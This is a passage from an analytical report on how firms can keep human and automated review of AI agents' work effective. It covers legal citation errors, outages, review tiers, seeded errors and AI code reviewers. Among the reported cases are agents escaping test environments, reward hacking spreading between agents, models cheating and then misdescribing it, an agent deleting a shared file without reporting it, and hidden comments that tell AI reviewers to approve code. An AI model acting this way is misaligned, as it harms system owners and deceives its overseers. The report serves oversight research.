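Those other mistakes suggest that the review had failed for reasons unrelated to AI. Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, describes the kind of manual review the firm was referring to, in which a junior lawyer prints out the cases and checks every citation, then a more senior associate does the same. Suppose each of them independently catches half of the errors. For 30 errors to remain after both checks, the original draft would have had to contain about 120. More likely, one or both of them rushed the check or skipped it.

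Time pressure may be part of the explanation. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that the motion was an emergency filing, submitted the day after the bankruptcy case reached the court. But Dietderich did not blame the deadline, and his letter does not explain who skipped which step. The letter shows that the firm recorded who had finished the training, but it mentions no record of whether anyone had looked up the cases in a particular filing. Training records alone cannot prove that lawyers who knew the rule also followed it.

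Boies Schiller Flexner, the law firm representing the Prince Group, found the errors. Lat points out in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that Boies Schiller had made AI errors itself the year before, and had later missed some in a filing by lawyers it was working with. Its lawyers may have caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors because they were on the other side of the case and had a strong reason to look for faults. Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers had less reason to suspect a colleague's work.

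Dietderich took responsibility and named nobody else, in keeping with a lawyer's duty to answer for what the firm files. Lat assumes that a junior lawyer did the research, but the letter does not say so. The firm corrected the motion and checked its other filings in the case. It found more clerical mistakes and one citation that confused two legal provisions. It did not attribute any of these errors to AI. It was also considering changes to its training and review.

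### Agents that left their test environments

AI laboratories run agents in closed-off test environments partly so that mistakes cannot affect anyone else. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had got out of such environments and broken into other systems, as Reuters noted in December. Nobody stopped the agents in time, and reading their work afterwards to find out what had happened came too late to protect the owners of those systems.

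### What was missing in each case

The cases differ in which of the four requirements for review (time, skill, information and authority) was missing, and in how much AI contributed.

| Case | What was missing, on the public evidence | Could it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Authority: no second person had to approve the change | Yes, but a person would have had to choose to delete the environment |
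| Advice from the old wiki page, March 2026 | Information: the engineer apparently did not know the advice was out of date | Yes, if the engineer had relied on the page directly |
| Outage of 5 March 2026 | Authority: the change bypassed the people who could have refused it | Yes, and on Amazon's account it did |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Information: the client did not know about the AI use, and nobody had established that the sources existed | Ordinary reference errors could have, but invented works would have been unlikely |
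| Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026 | Possibly time, but mainly a check that people did not carry out properly | The clerical errors could have, but probably not the invented citations |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Control: the limits failed before any reviewer could act | No |

None of these cases clearly shows that review capacity ran out. NDTV says that Amazon's engineers were releasing more code with AI and that this had caused problems in review. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Either could have left reviewers with less time, but no public account of the March outages describes reviewers having too much to read. The 5 March change skipped approval, so more reviewers would have helped only if something had forced it through review.

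There is no clear case of missing skill either. The lawyers knew how to look up a citation, and Deloitte's staff could have searched for a title. This doesn't necessarily make deskilling less of a concern, because these are mostly failures that outsiders could easily recognise, such as a website that is down or a court case that does not exist. If an analyst and a reviewer both lack the skill to see that a method is wrong, the client probably can't see it either, and the error may never become an incident. The biology team's single-fly calculation, for example, could easily have gone unnoticed.

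The professional cases also show that a check can fail even when all four requirements are met. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had the skill, access to the cases and the authority to hold back the motion, and even a rushed team had time to look up the most important citations. But they may have lacked a reason to expect errors in a colleague's draft, and their written policy, though strict, did not give them one.

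AI also contributed to these failures. It invented sources that a person would hardly ever invent, and at Amazon it apparently chose a drastic repair and gave bad advice. But Amazon's excessive permissions, old wiki page and bypassed approvals were ordinary organisational weaknesses, and fixing them would have prevented or limited its failures whether or not its engineers used AI.

### Why incident reports cannot give a failure rate

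Incident reports don't show how often failures occur, because they capture only some failures and don't count the occasions when one could have happened. Damien Charlotin, a legal technologist, keeps a list of court cases involving AI-invented material, and Lat reported in April 2026 that it had passed 1,300. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI over the same period. The known cases would be about 0.13% of a million filings, or 1.3% of 100,000. If courts and opponents notice only one case in five, the true rate would be five times higher in either calculation.

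How often people notice an error depends on who is looking. In a court case, the opposing side gains by finding mistakes in a filing. Deloitte's report was public, so an outside expert could read it, whereas most consultants' reports stay with the client. More than 22,000 users reported the 5 March outage to the tracking site Downdetector, but a wrong figure in an internal memo may never reach anyone who can recognise it. Organisations that investigate carefully may also appear to fail more often than others. Amazon reviews its operational incidents even when customers haven't noticed them, so it has more failures on record for a reporter to find.

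The count also depends on whether an AI failure means any incident involving an AI tool or only one caused by AI. Amazon says one of the March incidents involved an AI tool but had a cause unrelated to AI, so the count for that week is either one or zero.

Even with agreed definitions, a handful of incidents is too few to show whether AI makes failures more likely. Suppose AI has no effect on reliability and helps with half of all changes at a company. If four changes cause outages, there is a 31% chance that at most one of them involved AI. If AI helps with only a tenth of changes, there is a 34% chance that at least one involved AI. One AI-related outage out of four would be unsurprising in either case. To test whether AI changes are riskier, Amazon would have to count all its changes, with and without AI, and compare how often each kind fails on systems of similar importance. It may have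 these figures, but it has not published them.

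## How can a firm organise human supervision to keep pace?

Amazon's code safety reset applied stricter review only to systems that directly affect customers. Any firm whose agents produce more than its people can check must similarly choose what to review most closely. It can also cap each reviewer's load, make the work easier to check, limit the damage from missed errors and measure how many errors reviewers miss. Much of the advice on how to do this rests on expert judgement and on research in related fields such as aviation, so the evidence for each method needs to be weighed separately.

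### Sorting work by harm and reversibility

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules. People would review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, new, visible outside the organisation or taken with low confidence.

To set up such tiers, a firm lists the kinds of work its agents do. For each kind, it assesses how much harm the worst plausible error would do and whether anyone could undo the error before the harm occurred. It then chooses a level of checking for each tier and writes rules for assigning work to tiers. The rules should use facts the firm can verify, such as which files a change touches or whether it sends anything to a customer, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may also misjudge its risk.

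Users' reports suggest that most misbehaviour by AI agents does little harm, but a small share does severe harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. It rates 79% of them as negligible or minor, 17% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical. An AI model assigned the ratings and nobody verified the incidents, so these shares are only a rough guide. If a firm's own incidents follow a similar pattern, reviewers who check everything equally will spend most of their time preventing small losses.

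### Twenty reviews for a hundred outputs

Suppose the earlier team of five developers, who have time for 20 half-hour reviews a day, now receives 100 outputs a day from its agents. Ten make changes that are hard to undo, such as those affecting payments or customer data. Thirty make changes to features that customers would notice, but the team could reverse them within minutes. The other 60 are internal dashboards, documentation and similar work.

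All 100 go through automatic checks. Reviewers then read everything in the top tier and a random fifth of the middle tier. This adds up to 16 full reviews a day, or 80% of capacity, which leaves some slack for busy days.

In this hypothetical example, one output in ten has a fault, automatic checks catch half of the faults, and a full review catches half of the rest. The results over 20 working days would be as follows.

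| Tier | Outputs per day | Human review | Faults in 20 days | Caught by automatic checks | Caught by reviewers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | All | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 30 | One in five | 60 | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Bottom | 60 | None | 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The team could instead spend six minutes on each of the 100 outputs. If such a quick reading caught a tenth of the faults that the automatic checks had missed, the team would miss 90 faults, two fewer than with tiers. But nine of them would be in the top tier instead of five. If a missed fault costs $10,000 in the top tier, $500 in the middle and $20 at the bottom, the tiers reduce the total cost from about $105,000 to $65,000 because more of the missed faults occur where they do little harm.

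This benefit depends on sorting the work correctly. Suppose two of the 60 bottom-tier outputs each day belong in the top tier. For example, an agent might tidy up code that formats dates for a dashboard, when the invoicing program also uses that code to decide whether a payment is late. Over 20 days, about four of the 40 misplaced outputs would have a fault. The automatic checks test the dashboard but not the invoices, so they would miss all four. The team would then miss nine serious faults instead of the six it would have missed with correct sorting, and it may hear about the extra three only from customers.

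A reviewer could guard against this by checking five bottom-tier outputs a day, only to see whether they belong there. The chance of drawing at least one misplaced output is 16% on any day and 97% over 20 days, although the reviewer still has to recognise it. The firm should also record who moves work to a lower tier, since developers may be tempted to call a change low-risk to get it released sooner.

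### Why a clean sample can mislead

Checking one output in five is most informative when faults occur independently, but agents that work together can copy one another's mistakes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could cheat to pass an automatic check. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they saw any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

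Unintentional errors can spread in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes four agents organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment. One agent made up a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

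Suppose 2% of the team's middle-tier outputs contain a cheat on average, and reviewers sample six a day. If the cheats are independent, the reviewers have a 30% chance of finding none in ten days. If the cheats come in bursts, with none on most days but 40% of outputs affected on one day in 20, the chance is 61%. Agents that share their work can cause such bursts, so ten days without finding a cheat is weaker evidence that cheats are rare. The team should sample every day and from every group of agents. When it finds a cheat, it should check the group's other recent work and remove the cheat from the files the agents share, since marking it as rejected may not be enough.

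### Limiting each reviewer's load

Once the firm has decided what reviewers should read, it can protect their time with a load limit. The firm measures how long a proper review takes in each tier and sets a daily maximum per person, such as four half-hour reviews. When reviewers approach the limit, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the least important ones or adding reviewers.

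The main drawback of a limit on waiting work is that some work goes unfinished. If agents submit 24 changes a day that need full review and the team can review 20, the limit stops the queue from growing but leaves four changes a day undone. Managers may find this hard to accept, because they can see an idle agent more easily than a shallow review. Reviewers can also stay under the limit by approving items faster. The framework therefore suggests tracking how long items wait, how long reviewers spend on each, and how often they overrule the agent or refer work to someone else.

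Pausing an agent also has to work technically. The agent may have started other agents, which can keep running after it stops. The framework recommends passing every shutdown on to these agents and giving each one a maximum running time.

These are recommendations, and the framework reports no trial of load limits. The earlier evidence from patent offices supports having limits but doesn't show where to set them.

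Senior sign-off uses the time of senior staff, which is scarcer than that of other reviewers. It may be worthwhile because skilled people catch more problems, as Dissanayake and colleagues' small experiment suggested. But it also creates a second queue. Suppose one senior engineer can sign off 12 changes a day and the team sends all 10 of its daily top-tier changes. In the simple queueing model used earlier, each change takes an average of half a day to get through. If the senior engineer is away one day in five, average capacity falls to 9.6 changes a day and the queue keeps growing.

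Sign-off can also weaken the first review if colleagues assume the senior engineer will catch whatever they miss. A firm can shorten the queue by naming a deputy or by applying the rule only to its most critical systems. The senior engineer could instead approve the agent's plan before work starts, which takes less reading. However, Mitchell and colleagues note that developers already tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what an agent will do, so somebody still has to compare the result with the plan.

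### Smaller changes and staged release

An agent can produce a code change so large that no reviewer can keep track of it all. Teams can limit the size of each change, or tell agents to separate changes that only reorganise code from those that alter what it does. Rejecting a small change wastes little work, and reversing it leaves other improvements in place.

Splitting a change takes extra review time, though. If one reviewer needs five minutes to understand a change's purpose and 25 minutes to read it, five reviewers who each read one fifth would need 50 minutes in total, because each must first understand the purpose. They might also miss a fault that arises only when the parts work together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present all of it for review at once. This is compatible with splitting changes if each part is the smallest piece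 that makes sense on its own. Neither the arithmetic nor the recommendation shows how many more faults reviewers would catch.

Some methods are also easier to check than others. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was moving. A trained classifier could have used more information, but the lead researcher liked a simple speed threshold, shown as a line on a graph, because he could see whether the labels matched the movement.

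Staged release limits the harm from faults that reviewers miss. The team gives a new version to a small share of customers, compares its results with the old version's, and increases the share only if nothing looks wrong. If something does, the team rolls back to the old version.

The first stage of a release has to be large enough to reveal a fault. Suppose a shop takes 10,000 orders a day and a fault in a new version spoils one order in 200. Releasing the version to 1% of customers for a day gives a 39% chance of at least one spoiled order, and releasing it to 10% raises that chance to more than 99%. The larger stage finds the fault more reliably but harms more customers, because it spoils about five orders on average instead of half an order.

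Running two versions at once also takes work, and the method fails when nobody can see the fault. The figures will show a crash but may not show a small rounding error on invoices. Rollback can't recall an invoice that has been sent or restore deleted data that wasn't backed up. The team therefore has to test the rollback before release and still review irreversible actions in advance.

### How the design of agents weakens oversight

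Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and deploy agents makes people worse at overseeing them. An agent's user wants the task finished but also has to judge whether each step is safe. The agent's repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue". It also produces more plans, messages and tool results than the user can follow. Developers tend to display the information the system can easily supply instead of the information a person needs to spot a problem.

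The paper suggests that training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as successes, a tired user's hasty approval rewards the agent as much as a careful one. Training may then favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which lead to even less scrutiny. The paper presents this loop as a possibility that depends on developers using approvals without checking them against better evidence, and it suggests such checks as a remedy.

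The researchers agree that better explanations and records are necessary, but don't think they will solve the problem by themselves. Explanations can be wrong or can anchor a user's judgement, they point out, and no screen design relieves someone who has been approving requests all day. Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that oversight aids can improve understanding but also give the user more work.

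A more basic objection is that well-aligned agents will eventually need little human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that developers haven't shown this yet and that current safety rules still require oversight. Their reply justifies supporting reviewers today, but it doesn't establish how much review a more reliable agent would need.

The position paper proposes changes to both the agent's design and the organisation around it. Developers should let users set limits in advance and have the agent request input only on decisions that need human judgement. At important moments, the system could prompt users to state the assumption their approval depends on. Firms should give reviewers breaks, assign long tasks to several people in shifts, and not let people review work if they benefit from its approval. The paper draws on earlier research into attention and automation but doesn't test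 the proposals together.

### Recording a judgement first and rotating reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence them too early. The reviewer receives the task and the data, writes down an answer, then looks at the AI's answer and explains any difference. The record also lets the firm check later how often the AI's answers changed reviewers' minds, and whether those changes were correct.

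This is practical for grading an exercise, but for a long report it would mean doing most of the work twice. A reviewer of code can instead write down what the program should produce for a few inputs. In Dissanayake and colleagues' billing task, writing down the correct balance after a refund would have given participants a test that exposed the defect. The method fails if reviewers write something too vague to be proved wrong, or if they defend their first answer when shown a better one.

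The main support for having reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer is research showing that people lean towards that answer when they see it first. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so reviewers may skip this step if it is optional. The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment all saw a suggested grade first, so the experiment didn't measure how much an independent first judgement would have helped.

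Rotation addresses reviewers' tendency to stop looking for errors after weeks of finding none. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney advises moving reviews between teams, appointing an "AI skeptic" each week to look for missed errors, and sometimes bringing in outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

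A new reviewer may question something that a regular reviewer has stopped noticing. But the newcomer needs more time and may not know, for instance, that the invoicing program uses some of the dashboard's code. Keeping one regular reviewer and rotating the second would preserve some of that knowledge. The case for rotation here rests on expert advice and Bainbridge's point about the limits of human watchfulness.

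### Measuring what reviewers catch

A firm can measure directly whether these methods work by seeding errors, which means adding deliberately faulty items to the work under review. Approvals alone don't show this, because careful and careless reviewers both approve good work. Someone who isn't reviewing prepares items that resemble the AI's real mistakes and inserts them at random. The firm records whether reviewers find the specific fault in each seeded item, and blocks the release of these items to customers.

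*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests using past work to test reviewers. Experts with plenty of time decide which old items were faulty, and the firm then measures how many of those reviewers catch under their normal load. In another test, reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished task and identify where someone could have stepped in.

The results let a firm estimate how many natural errors it is missing. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors and find nine natural ones, there were probably about 15 natural errors, so they missed about six. But if natural errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 30% of them, there were about 30 and reviewers missed about 21. Digit errors would be easy to plant, but Beck and colleagues found that people catch these far more often than errors that take knowledge of the rules to spot.

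Small samples also limit what a firm can learn. Suppose the team of five seeds one error a day and catches 12 of 20 in a month. Its true catch rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. Each person has seen only four of the errors. If all five are equally skilled and catch 60% on average, there is a 50% chance that at least one of them catches all four, so a manager who rewards a perfect score may be rewarding luck.

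Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss a seeded error should take a break, change tasks or get more training. Coney would share the results anonymously with the whole team. Either is fairer than using a few misses in a performance review. Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to improve the measure instead of the review. For example, a reviewer can meet a minimum reading time by leaving the page open.

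Seeded errors may also help with Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox. In the earlier example, a reviewer needed $250 for each error caught if only 1% of items were wrong. If the firm seeds errors into 4% of items and pays only for catching those, $62.50 per catch is enough. The firm knows these errors are real, so nobody has to confirm them. This works only if reviewers can't tell seeded errors from natural ones.

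Performance improved after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which gives some support for telling reviewers what they missed. The experiment doesn't show that seeded errors keep professional reviewers attentive for months.

### When an agent should interrupt someone

Agents also take up people's attention by asking questions. If each answer takes five minutes, six answers take as long as one full 30-minute review. But a good question can prevent an error that a reviewer might miss. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention.

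In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest delivery date a manager will accept for a purchase. The agent can search old records for it, ask the manager, or do work that doesn't depend on it. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The aim is to minimise the combined burden of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

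Consider an agent that has asked its question, has no other work left and finds that the manager is busy. With simpler letters than the paper's, another search is worthwhile if

q × (h + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that a search succeeds, c is the cost of a search, h is the cost of the manager's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, and a is the chance that the manager is available in any period. Suppose h and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The left side is then 0.9, so the agent should search. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After five failures the left side is below 0.1, and the agent should wait for the manager.

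An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking the manager a question sooner, because the manager may answer while it does that work. A firm that judges agents by how rarely they ask questions would discourage early questions.

Which question the manager should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In one example, task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, answering A first is slightly better. If there is also a third task that only the manager can resolve, it is better to answer B first, because A's agent will probably succeed by itself and leave the manager free for the third.

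Wang and colleagues turn this into a rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the rule cost an average of 18% to 31% less than three simpler rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. They also tested it with agents running GPT-6.1 Sol on purchasing tasks. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the rule cost an average of 11% less than a version that ignored how tasks delay each other. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, it saved nothing compared with that version or with always asking.

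In this test, a script that gave correct answers stood in for the person. The model also assumes that agents never guess, whereas a real agent may guess wrongly and carry on without telling anyone. It leaves out fatigue by treating each answer as equally demanding, however many came before it. The model supports collecting agents' questions in one place and letting agents withdraw them, but it is little help in estimating how many questions a person can answer well in a day.

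### Authority to refuse without penalty

Measuring and protecting attention achieves little if a reviewer who finds a problem can't act on it. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, order a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. They also say this work needs its own time and staff. A firm should also keep work blocked when a reviewer doesn't respond, or a long queue will lead to automatic approval.

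Refusing also has to be as easy as approving. If only refusals require a written explanation, reviewers have a reason to approve, as suggested by Sterz and colleagues' observation about people who must report each overruling. A firm can require a short reason for both, leave refusals out of delivery targets, and send disputes to someone who doesn't gain from the release. Bankers seem to recognise the problem. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported by American Banker, 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety arrangements and 27% chose misaligned incentives.

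Reviewers with the authority to stop work will cause delays when they are wrong, and some may refuse work merely to protect themselves. A firm won't learn much from counting refusals, because a month without any could mean that the work was good or that reviewers were afraid to object. A better test is to plant an obvious fault and see whether the work stops after the reviewer objects. If a manager releases it anyway, the reviewer doesn't have that authority in practice.

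### How the choice of model changes the load

How much supervision a firm needs also depends on which AI model it uses. The maker's name alone is a poor guide, because models from the same maker can differ widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

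Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a task or crossing a boundary. Faisal describes one agent that had to free up shared storage and deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it.

If the models cheated at the same rates on the team's own work, the best would cheat on about one of its 100 daily outputs and the worst on about 63. Sorting and sampling could be reasonable with the best model, but with the worst the team would have little reason to trust unreviewed outputs, so it could safely use only about 20 a day. Real rates will differ, because these scenarios test for cheating and many everyday tasks offer less opportunity for it. The results also don't count honest mistakes, so a model that rarely cheats may still need close review.

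A firm could test the models it is considering on its own past tasks and have experts inspect the steps as well as the results. Asking the agent whether it cheated cannot replace this inspection. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, they described this as wrong less than half the time. The institute adds that cheating could mislead users where success is hard to verify, which is also where reviewers need the most time.

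Checking an AI's work can cost more than the AI itself. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. Suppose a half-hour review costs $30. If a model costs $1 per output and half of its outputs need review, the average cost per output, including review, is $16. If a model costs $5 per output and a sixth of its outputs need review, the average is $10.

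Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a choice between using only AI that has proved highly reliable and using less reliable AI under strict human oversight. Strict oversight gives people more chances to use and develop their skills. Using only highly reliable AI saves review time, but reviewers will find so few errors that the firm may need to plant some to check whether they are still looking.

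## Can AI systems take over the reviewing?

A firm that runs short of reviewers can have another AI system check the work. An automated reviewer is cheap and doesn't get tired, so if it caught errors as well as a person does, much of the shortage would disappear. Most of the evidence on how well AI reviewers perform comes from software, where researchers can often find out later which changes contained a bug.

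### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is usually a coding agent with different instructions. It receives a description of the task and a copy of the program with the proposed change applied. It can also open other files, search the code and run tests. For the billing change in the earlier example, it might read the four edited files, search for other code that rounds currency, and report that refunds still follow the old rule.

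In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested a reviewer that gives a pass or fail verdict and a list of findings. Its instructions allowed it to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a significant fault in how the program works. Remarks about style, security or speed went to the developer as comments and could not block the change.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 75% of the steps agents took during reviews were reading and searching, and only 8% were running code. Agents may therefore miss bugs that show up only when the program runs. A review by the best model took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

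Each team decides whether the AI reviewer's findings are comments that a developer can ignore or whether a change must pass the review before anyone merges it. Trust My Bot, the company where Shen and Zhang work, makes a tool that requires a pass. Either way, people still have to settle disputed findings and decide whether the change was worth making, and someone remains accountable for it.

### Anthropic's test on past incidents

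In June 2026 Anthropic reported a test of its automated reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. The company found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of these bugs before release and missed the rest. Catching a third is a substantial gain, because Anthropic's engineers had missed all of them.

The figure doesn't account for false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to every change would catch every bug. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week, ten of which contain a bug that would cause an incident. A reviewer that catches a third of them gives about three useful warnings. If it also objects to 5% of the sound changes, it gives about 50 false alarms, so only one warning in 16 is real. Developers would soon stop reading the warnings carefully. If it objected to only 1% of the sound changes, one warning in four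 would be real.

A test on past bugs may also be a poor guide to future ones. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and it may make different mistakes from the engineers who wrote the older code. The test also covers only bugs that caused an incident and that somebody then traced, so it would leave out a small rounding error that no customer noticed.

A retrospective test also can't show whether people check less once they have the tool. Suppose engineers catch 60% of faults by themselves, and the AI catches a third of those they miss. The share of faults that go undetected falls from 40% to 27%. But if the engineers check less and catch only 40%, the undetected share is 40% again, the same as without the tool.

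### How many bugs current reviewers catch

Yang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft built a larger test from the history of 98 open-source projects. They collected 1,000 bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Agents then reviewed those pull requests without being told that they contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug among its first five findings 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier.

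Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs they had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 similar tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of other code or of how the program behaves when it runs. In the open-source tests, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the code was supposed to do.

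Other tests give lower figures. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best systems caught only about a third of 174 known bugs. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would greatly overestimate its ability to find bugs.

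The results of Pereira and colleagues are more consistent with those of Yang and colleagues than they seem. Pereira and colleagues tested older models and used only bugs that had survived until somebody reported a problem with the merged code. Both teams tested GPT-5-mini, which caught 34% of these bugs and 33% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' study that human reviewers had missed. Much of the difference between the headline figures therefore probably comes from the newer models and easier bugs in Yang and colleagues' study.

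Shen and colleagues set a harder test, using 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter ones. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. Opus, the largest of the three, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and none of the nine combinations of model and effort did better than 45%.

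The nine reviewers rejected an average of about 9% of the correct changes. If 17% of incoming changes were wrong, and a reviewer accepted 45% of those and rejected 9% of the correct ones, 9% of the merged changes would be wrong. This reduction is useful, but the reviewer would still be far from reliable. The stricter tests may also make the reviewers look worse than they are, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change got wrong.

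### The case for ending human code review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues that AI agents have made human review of most code redundant. He lists the purposes of code review as finding bugs, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. He cites research at Microsoft which found that human reviewers seldom catch deep errors in logic and mostly comment on style and small improvements. By late 2025, agents could resolve more than 70% of the real bug reports in a standard test, up from under 2%. They can also read a whole program, run its tests and explain it to a newcomer on request.

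Monperrus calls having people review AI-written code a "dead end", because reviewers approve plausible code once its tests pass while the queue of changes keeps growing. Developers at large firms spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. He argues that as agents improve, there are fewer bugs that only a person would catch, but a person's time costs as much as before. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result.

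Monperrus's criticism of human review fits much of the evidence on skimming and missed defects, but weak human review doesn't show that agents review well. Fixing a reported bug is also easier in one respect than noticing an unreported one. His argument depends on the premise that human review of routine changes is already not worthwhile, which he doesn't measure. He lists a controlled comparison of agents and people as future research, and concedes that without one, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

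In the study by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs and human reviewers caught 50%, while their combined catches came to 82.1%. On these figures, dropping the people would lose about 10 percentage points and dropping the AI would lose 32. The 50% is not a true detection rate, because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. The count also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

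Those 10 points may not be worth half an hour of a colleague's time for an internal dashboard, but they probably are for a payment system. Human reviewers were also better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents could handle review alone only for narrow changes where an error would do little harm. Monperrus also wants people to approve high-risk changes, so they disagree mainly about the large amount of ordinary work in between.

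Unlike human reviewers, agents can also be manipulated by instructions that an attacker hides in code comments, such as an instruction to approve the code. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem. It matters most for projects that accept code from strangers, which are also the projects he expects to benefit most from faster review.

### When checkers miss the same errors

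To reduce missed bugs, Monperrus suggests having several agents review a change and approving it only if they agree. This helps only to the extent that the agents miss different bugs. Catalini and colleagues expect AI checkers to share blind spots with the AI they check, because the systems have similar designs. In their model, more computing power makes AI checks cheaper, so a firm can afford to check more of its work and its records look better. But if the checker and the agent make the same mistakes, undetected errors can rise even as the records improve. Catalini and colleagues do not measure how much the mistakes overlap.

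Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 80% of what the first missed, so 4% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing, so 20% get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that gets past both is

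p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

When both miss rates are 20%, this comes to 4% plus r times 16%.

| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 1 (always the same misses) | 20% |

The two middle correlations were measured by Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 openly available models judge the same true and false statements. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. On average, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At these levels, a second checker in the example still stops at least half of the errors that the first one misses, but that is not enough to get down to 4%.

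Choosing a checker from a different model family also helped only a little. Both models in a pair accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% of the time when they came from different families. With another type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A more independent checker can also leave the firm no better off if it makes more mistakes of its own.

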